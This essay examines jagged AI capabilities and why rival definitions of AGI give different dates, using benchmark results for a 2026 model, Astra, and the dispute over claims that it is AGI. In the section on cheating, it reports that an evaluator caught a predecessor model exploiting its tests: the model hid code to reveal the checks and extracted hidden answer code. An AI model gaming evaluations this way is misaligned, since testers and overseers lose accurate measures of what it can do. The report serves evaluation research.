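# Jagged AI Capabilities and the Problem of Dating "Human-Level" AI

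## What jagged capability is and why it troubles milestones

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses relative to the human pattern. A jagged system outperforms most people, and sometimes specialists, at one task but fails at another that most people find easy. This makes it hard to date "human-level" AI, because a single date only makes sense if the relevant abilities arrive at about the same time.

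GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of jagged capability. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra and five other models on 55 computer-vision benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and compared the results with human scores where those existed. On mathematics problems that come with a picture, Astra scored 92.5% and people scored 78.7%. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on short questions about pictures, keeping only questions that three people had all answered correctly. Astra scored 27.5% on the counting questions, even though it had three tries at each one and needed only one right answer. None of the seven other models did better.

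Some of Astra's misses are odd. One picture shows many coloured rings, and the question is how many match the ring inside a red box. The correct answer is 106, but Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts. Counting the rings is "easy" only in the sense that a patient person can do it. Another item, which takes no patience, shows a cartoon fox facing the viewer with its eyes turned to the left. Astra answered all three times that the fox was looking at the viewer.

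The 27.5% score overstates the weakness. After people had approved the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that current models already answered reliably, so the score is a poor measure of how often Astra miscounts in ordinary use. On the existing counting benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues used, Astra scored 82.7%, compared with 94.0% for people. Astra still counts worse than people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the pictures. In plain visual recognition, the gap is wider than on those counting benchmarks, with Astra at 77.0% and people at 98.9%.

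Examples like these go out of date quickly, and many outdated ones still circulate. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that the leading models of 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice. Two years later, Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, again with three tries, although those questions had been filtered in the same way as the counting ones. Another popular example was reading analogue clocks. When the ClockBench test of this skill first appeared, people scored 89.1% and the best model 13.3%, as The Decoder reported. A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists people at 90.7% and the best model at 39.4%, but its entries stop around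 Gemini 3 Pro and don't include Astra.

Newer models have their own weaknesses. By late November 2026, OpenAI had replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that the new model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, without a human baseline for comparison.

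### Uneven compared with whom

Every tool is better at some tasks than others. A pocket calculator adds faster than any person but, as The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* points out, that never made it a substitute for an accountant. People don't find this puzzling because they don't expect a machine that can do arithmetic to have judgement too.

Jagged AI capabilities are surprising because people's skills do go together, at least loosely. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a person's skill at one thing often predicts their ability at similar things, but this is not true of current AI. Researchers at Apple showed this with school arithmetic in 2025. They took word problems that models could solve and added an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially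 worse, which a teacher would not expect of a pupil who had solved the original problem.

Jaggedness describes a comparison between AI and human abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept": an AI system looks jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths differs from ours. They compare models with groups of people because individuals are jagged too, since nobody is equally good at everything. On their account, a system is smooth if its peaks and valleys fall where the human ones do, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything. A system's overall strength therefore doesn't determine whether it is jagged. The choice of group matters, because a profile that looks smooth next to average adults may look jagged next to experts.

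Capability is also uneven at a much finer grain than "good at mathematics, bad at counting". A model can answer one prompt correctly and a near-identical prompt wrongly, and the user cannot tell beforehand which will happen. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares this to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks a model has mastered. The planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The average over spans therefore makes the bridge look safer than it feels to cross. Gans's model is stylised, and the arithmetic holds only if a user's tasks fall evenly along the bridge. They may not, because a user who learns where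 the pylons are can stay near them.

A capability profile keeps such differences visible by listing a system's scores on a stated set of tasks or abilities separately instead of averaging them. The vision study by Rasheed and colleagues provides one for Astra. It gives human scores for 16 capabilities, and Astra equals or beats people on five of them, including reading text and interpreting charts. The floor of a profile is the level a system reaches on its weakest abilities. Among the 16, Astra scored lowest in microscopy and pathology, with 23.8% against 82.0% for people, although on questions about medical images more generally it scored 86.0% against 45.5% for people. Astra could often find a cell nucleus on a slide but then fail to identify its type.

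### Where the idea comes from

Researchers noticed this unevenness long before anyone called it "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. Morris and colleagues summarise him as saying that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people regard as signs of intelligence turned out to be easier for computers than tasks a small child does without thinking.

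Astra's trouble with foxes and rings fits Moravec's paradox, but its record with robots fits less well. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which the model steered a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as bending, picking things up and handing them over. Without any worked examples, Astra succeeded in 110 of 150 attempts on five of the tasks. On a sixth, which involved two tables, it failed all 17 recorded attempts. The paradox would have predicted trouble with all six. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes real kitchens and warehouses hard, so the result weakens the paradox but doesn't refute it.

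Language models made the unevenness harder to describe because their strengths and weaknesses no longer divided between thinking and perceiving. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which computers had done perfectly for decades.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023 with a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on realistic consulting tasks. AI substantially improved their performance on tasks inside what the study called the "jagged technological frontier" and worsened it on tasks outside, even though, as Gans stresses, the two kinds of task appeared similar. People could not tell which side of the frontier a task fell on from how hard it seemed.

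The drop in performance outside the frontier is the more informative part of that result. If the consultants had been able to see where the frontier was, they could have ignored the AI beyond it and done no worse than without it. But the experiment measured people working with AI, so the drop reflects both the model's weakness and the consultants' misplaced trust. It is therefore stronger evidence that the frontier is hard to see than it is of what the model could or could not do alone.

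Mollick later drew the idea as a diagram, which Toner adapts in her talk. A dashed line joins tasks that seem about equally difficult to people. The frontier of what AI can do repeatedly crosses that line, so some of these tasks lie well inside the frontier, some on it and some beyond it.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, popularised a related term, "jagged intelligence", in 2024. "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express, adding that it is not always obvious which is which. In humans, he noted, many abilities are strongly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, to show how jaggedness emerges in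 such a small setting.

### Why rival definitions come apart

Karpathy's remark about children explains why people describe AI in school years. If I know that a child reads like an average ten-year-old, I can guess fairly well from that one number how she does sums, ties her shoes and follows a story.

The best-known chart of this kind is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. It shows the computing power behind successive models rising over time, with a scale on the right that equates GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler. The line then continues straight to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?" Toner regards the chart as the epitome of a view that leaves out jaggedness, and calls the scale her least favourite vertical axis of all time. The models of 2024 illustrate her objection because they fit no single level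 on the scale. They answered doctoral-level science questions but could not reliably count line crossings, which Toner thought her three-year-old might manage within a year.

The chart's ladder is poorly suited to dating milestones, though the chart can be defended as a rough summary and its last label does carry a question mark. A milestone is a named level of capability that people treat as reached on a particular date. Each one needs a threshold, the score or condition that must be met for it to count as reached. Any reasonable threshold for "human level" sits on nearly the same rung of a ladder, but when capabilities are jagged, the date depends on which abilities the threshold includes.

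The most debated milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks. Some require most tasks and others all; some count only economically valuable work, while others are based on how efficiently a system learns something new. In a 2026 essay, Toner argues that these differences used to be harmless. If AI had progressed evenly, say from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Because progress is jagged, AI may meet one definition long before it meets another.

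Suppose there are ten abilities and two definitions of AGI, one that requires human level on most of them and one that requires it on all. If the ten improve together and reach human level during 2027, both definitions give 2027. If six get there in 2025 and the last one in 2035, the first definition gives 2025 and the second gives 2035, even if people using the different definitions agree on every test result in between.

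Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point to from far away but not from inside. The term was clear enough in the early 2000s, when the alternative was software that could only do narrow tasks such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Now different people use it to mean different things. Toner cites serious claims that AGI had already arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, as well as serious predictions that it is a decade or more away. Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the evidence, or from an interest in announcing success, so it does not by itself prove that people mean different things by AGI.

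Toner's argument also depends on the gaps lasting. The people she criticises often agree that AI is uneven today, but expect the unevenness to vanish once AI can do AI research and fix its own weak spots. If that happened within months, rival definitions would again give nearly the same date. Toner concedes that they may be right. The counting results in HumanSightBench came a year and a half after the first claim on her list, and AI still did not meet a definition that required everything people find easy.

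The drop-in remote worker is another milestone that depends on levelling. It means an AI system that can take over a remote employee's whole job without the employer reorganising the work. A job includes its dull parts, so the system's weakest abilities matter more here than its strongest. In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Toner describes, the company's model Claude ran a small office shop, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. But it failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and at times gave customers a made-up address for their payments. An owner would have had to keep an employee to supervise it. Toner doubts that a true drop-in worker will arrive before less complete systems have transformed everything around it.

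The launch of Astra produced the kind of disagreement her argument would lead us to expect. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player must discover, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software around a model) that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with a neutral one. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This surprised even ARC Prize, which built the test and had expected such efficiency to keep setting people apart from AI, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that when people look back for the moment AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers replied that closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world and that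 a near-perfect score on them does not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. None of them disputed that Astra had done very well on the puzzles, but they disagreed about what else a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

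## Stating what "human-level" means before testing for it

Testing whether an AI system has reached human level first requires four choices: which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how many tasks it has to pass, and whether it has to match those people or replace them. Most definitions leave some of these choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Two people can therefore agree on this definition and still disagree about whether any given model meets it.

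### How each choice can change the verdict

The range of tasks that count toward human-level AI has shrunk over the years. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. But machines still struggled to handle objects, and common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Each change removed tasks that machines did badly, so the milestone moved closer even if the machines had not improved.

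François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. This definition, which Toner quotes, doesn't rely on a fixed list of tasks. A model that knows a great deal but learns slowly would not qualify, no matter how many exams it passed.

The number of tasks a system must pass matters just as much. On four of the comparisons in the vision study by Rasheed and colleagues (mathematics with pictures, medical images, counting and plain recognition), Astra averages 84.6% and people average 79.3%, so Astra is above human level on average. But it beats people on only two of the four, so it falls short if "human-level" requires beating them on most or all tasks. Astra scored 23.8% on a fifth comparison, microscopy and pathology, where people scored 82.0%. Including it lowers Astra's average to 72.4% and raises the human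 average to 79.8%, which puts Astra below human level on average too.

Even people at the same company disagree about how many human abilities AI must match. Toner's list of definitions includes one from Google DeepMind that requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, requires a system to have *all* human cognitive capabilities. On the figures above, a jagged system could meet the company's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

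Whether a model counts as human-level on a task can depend on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues consider two comparison groups, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Data on ordinary adults are easier to find, but experts are the more useful comparison where safety or money is at stake. For example, to judge whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous, it makes sense to compare the model with expert programmers, since most adults can't hack anything. A much stricter standard would be to match the best person in every field, which no single person does.

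Finally, it is easier to match people at a task than to replace them. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He said that it "got the job done", but that he had to babysit it for three hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The model would pass a test of whether the playlists were moved, but not a test of whether it could replace Halperin, who might have done the job faster himself.

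Forecasts for the two milestones differ by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but full automation of labour doesn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. Part of the gap probably reflects how the experts reacted to the wording, since it is hard to see what would keep people in work for another 69 years if machines could do everything better for less money. The forecasts also predate Astra. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a date for one kind of milestone as a date for the other.

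### Comparing three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Of the well-known definitions, this is the most commercial and the closest to describing the replacement of human workers, because a highly autonomous system works without somebody directing every step.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale, Levels of AGI, instead of a single threshold. It runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". An Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to Scientific American, the researchers put ChatGPT and Gemini at this level. Competent AGI best fits what people had previously meant by "AGI". Aguilera Briones, relying on sources from 2024 and 2025,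 reports that no public system had reached it.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a more specific standard, which requires an AI's thinking to be at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". They break this down into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. They compare the AI with what one educated person can often do, because pooling the knowledge of all educated people would produce a superhuman standard. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

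| Definition | Which tasks | Which people | How many tasks | Match or replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", with no group named | Most | Outperform, with enough autonomy to come close to replacing |
| Levels of AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks, with no fixed list | Unskilled people at the Emerging level, with a higher standard at each level above | No number given | Match or exceed |
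| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | All | Match or exceed |

The charter's "most" is imprecise because work can be counted by hours, wages or number of occupations, and each count could give a different answer. "Work" also includes physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying unless someone decides to exclude them. "Levels of AGI" has a similar gap. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led both that paper and the later one on jaggedness, told Scientific American that finding the right tasks for comparing machines with people was still "an active area of research".

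### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

The charter's definition is the hardest to apply to Astra because the available scores measure something else. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's own figures alongside the definition. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows.

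These figures show progress towards autonomy, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people. An office worker might score 50% or 95% on the same office tasks, and without that number we can't tell whether Astra's 59.3% is better or worse. Three tests of computer work also can't represent most of the economy. Aguilera Briones treats economic definitions as undecided until there is evidence of AI substituting for labour, which seems right for Astra too. If the definition includes physical jobs, Astra almost certainly doesn't meet it.

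Astra's rating on the Levels of AGI depends on which tasks are tested, and the framework doesn't list them. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every game level, which is strong evidence that it can pick up new skills. If a task list contained only games, software and text, Astra might well count as Competent or better. But Morris and colleagues now hold that a system's weakest ability determines its level, and Astra is well behind humans in visual recognition, which takes no special training. If the list included that task, a strict reading would keep Astra off even the Emerging level. ChatGPT reached that level in 2023 because it only had to do well on a wide range of tasks.

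The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives the clearest answer, which is that Astra probably isn't AGI, although the evidence is indirect. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, which reached 57% of the way to AGI and scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 came out a year before Astra, so its score can't be assumed to apply to Astra, but Astra may still have the same gap in memory. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* credits Astra with learning during the ARC puzzles but says that "the learning dies with the run". This is an observation by analysts, not a result from the memory tests. AGI on this definition requires a perfect score, so a single lasting gap is enough to rule it out, and Astra's weakness in visual recognition would also count against it. Astra could still be 60% or 95% of the way there.

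Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on AI systems in general. He took the claim that they are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. He chose the definitions and was the only rater, and his evidence predates Astra. The verdict from Chollet's definition looks the most out of date. It relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of a set of ARC puzzles that people find easy, and Astra has since done far better on the set's successor.

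### The September 2026 dispute over Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman said of AGI, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard, and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

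Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman shared the post and announced that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to Astra, the model before it or the one after. Brockman believes that AGI exists, but his statement leaves open which of the three models marked its arrival.

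Neither man offered a definition, though Huang had used one in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang told Fridman that AGI was already here. Fortune (2026) called this definition "a very unusual metric". Huang's September post didn't mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that such a company remains hypothetical until somebody builds one with AI. Sims observes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that Huang's evidence also changed, from the popularity of AI agents in March to Astra in September.

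Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer. Astra trained on Nvidia's chips, and in the same announcement he promised that 400,000 more were on the way (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). That doesn't make him wrong, but a claim from an interested party needs a definition that others can check.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because ARC's puzzles have fixed rules and a clear goal, while much of life has neither.

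Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected mainly that Astra's abilities were not broad enough. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he granted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence that it had reached the required level in general. He also complained that Huang was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two of the ten items he and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet at the end of 2024. On launch day he had written that, as far as he knew, no AI had met any of them.

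The list mixes very different standards. Roytburg presents it as a way to make the "well-educated adult" concrete, and some items fit that description, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. Another item is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester's analysts accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-wrote the definition with Hendrycks but judged Astra by a list that in places looks more like superintelligence.

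The list does set a higher standard, but Marcus didn't invent the bet to exclude Astra, because it predates both Astra and the definition. Returning to the standard of a well-educated adult wouldn't support Huang's claim either, because Astra probably falls short of that too. Forrester calls Astra "competent AGI", but by a much lower standard. Its first stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. This drops the requirement that a system be able to replace people, along with most of what "general" normally means.

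The participants broadly accept the same test results. Marcus disagrees with Huang and Brockman chiefly about how many tasks a system must pass, since they point to the tasks it does best and he asks for competence across the full range. ARC Prize is more concerned with which tasks count, and Forrester disagrees with Marcus about which people to use as the standard. Huang and Brockman could narrow the dispute by stating their choices on these questions, although they might then have to withdraw the claim.

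### Whether any threshold marks a break

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for the right threshold is misguided. In 2025, after several commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability marks a break in AI's effects on the world. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had obviously succeeded and affected the war at once. In their view, it would not be obvious that AGI had been achieved, and its effects would not be immediate. Companies would still have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to adapt the law. These changes took decades with electricity and computers. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

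They also argue that OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world as much as the state of a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the model can show.

The days after Huang's announcement fit their account fairly well. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, although companies more dependent on OpenAI did better. Halperin considers shares a poor guide and prefers real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As a rule of thumb, he expects them to rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors foresee. Astra barely moved these rates. He also pointed Roytburg to a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average by more than a tenth of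 a percentage point around major model releases. But we can't tell from bond prices whether investors stayed calm because AGI makes no sudden difference, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or because they don't think Astra is AGI.

The argument is weaker against thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely without help. OpenAI says Astra is the first model to cross this threshold, and the company restricted its most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. An attacker could use such a model without waiting for the economy to reorganise. OpenAI could act on this threshold because it was defined by the capability that mattered.

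Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still reject AGI as a milestone. They already allow that self-improving AI might bring abrupt changes, and they want early warning of it, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't measure self-improvement. Toner reaches a similar practical conclusion and advises people who expect a sudden change to name what would cause it, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

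A declaration of AGI can also have consequences because people have written the term into documents. Aguilera Briones discusses contracts that grant or end rights when AGI arrives, and Scientific American notes that some governments refer to AGI in their strategies and policies. These consequences come from lawyers and officials rather than from a jump in capability, but a company with such a contract would still have good reason to act on a declaration.

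Morris and colleagues agree that AI could have large effects before AGI, but they want to keep the concept of AGI. They propose thinking of its levels as "a floor of capability above which spikes rise". The floor shows how general a system is, and the spikes show where it may have large effects before its other abilities catch up. They think systems with a floor at the Emerging level are less likely to transform society, whatever their spikes, because a system that is brilliant at mathematics but can't remember or plan is of limited use. If the floor rises to Competent, the same spikes might be enough to replace workers in some sectors. A rising floor would also be a warning of danger, because a complex attack requires a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

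This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is useless as a concept, because a floor can be informative even if nothing dramatic happens when a system reaches it. But the link between floors and effects is still a hypothesis. Morris and colleagues didn't measure the floors of a range of models and compare them with what those models later did.

Astra is an awkward case for them because its visual recognition is well below that of ordinary people, yet its peak in cybersecurity was high enough for OpenAI to restrict access. Perhaps hacking doesn't require strong vision, or perhaps peaks become dangerous at a lower floor than they expect. The floor also depends on which tasks are tested. Astra's lowest score is 77.0% among the four vision scores averaged earlier, but 23.8% when microscopy and pathology are included. Anyone who reports a system's floor therefore also has to publish the list of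 tasks.

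## Fixing the test conditions: reliability, tools and choice of tasks

Two people who agree on what "human-level" means can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they test it differently. They may require different success rates, such as 50% or 80%, or disagree about whether the model can keep its earlier reasoning or should have it deleted after every step. They may also choose different tasks, and even within software engineering, the same model does very well on some tasks and very badly on others.

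### How often the model has to succeed

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

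METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it uses an average of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

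The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The exponent β sets how steeply the curve falls. *How to game the METR plot* explains that METR estimates both β and the horizon from the model's results. In practice the curve is shallow, so the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. They would almost coincide if success dropped sharply at a certain task length.

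GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Tasks therefore have to be about five and a half times shorter for its success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. These two values determine the whole curve relating task length to success rate, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task. The model therefore meets the milestone "can do one-hour software tasks" at a 50% threshold but not at an 80% threshold. Its 99% horizon on the same curve is about half a minute.

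METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Newer models have much longer horizons than GPT-5, but METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them has not closed.

A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again therefore helps with only some of its failures. A 50% rate may be enough for someone who can easily check the output, but someone who can't check it needs a much higher rate.

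METR takes its task lengths mostly from people who succeeded, so a model's 80% horizon doesn't show how often a professional given the same task would have failed. The horizon therefore doesn't establish the point where a model becomes as reliable as a person.

### When the model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

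METR worked out Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, from Anthropic, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR warned that none of the three is a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

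The version of the suite that METR used for Sol has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, according to its release notes (METR, 2026). METR considers any horizon above 16 hours measured on this suite to be unreliable.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

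How to score the cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer wants the job done as specified, so a model that cheats has failed, even if it could have done the job honestly. But a safety assessor who wants to know the most a model could do has reason to worry that 11.3 hours is too low. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different wording might have given a different horizon.

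### Tools and memory

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with two different harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations.

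OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after Sol scored badly on the puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

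For Astra, memory mattered more than how long the model was allowed to think. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models because it gives every model the same interface. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

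ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses, since people can build the solution into them. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies less to the adapter that Astra used. Any developer using OpenAI's models can switch on its general memory-management features, and they contain no strategy for the puzzles.

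The 62.7% score is therefore better for ranking Astra against other companies' models, and the 99.9% for judging what a customer could get out of Astra, since a customer has no reason to delete the model's memory after each move. Future models might not need this help, and ARC Prize believes that a real AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with the Standard harness.

Neither score is simply a percentage of the human level. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the environments, but the score also depends on how many moves a player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This can't be compared directly with Astra's scores, even though the lower one, 62.7%, is above it, because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set of games, which its testing policy describes as easier than the public set. Astra most clearly outperformed people by using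 fewer moves, a result it achieved with the adapter. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

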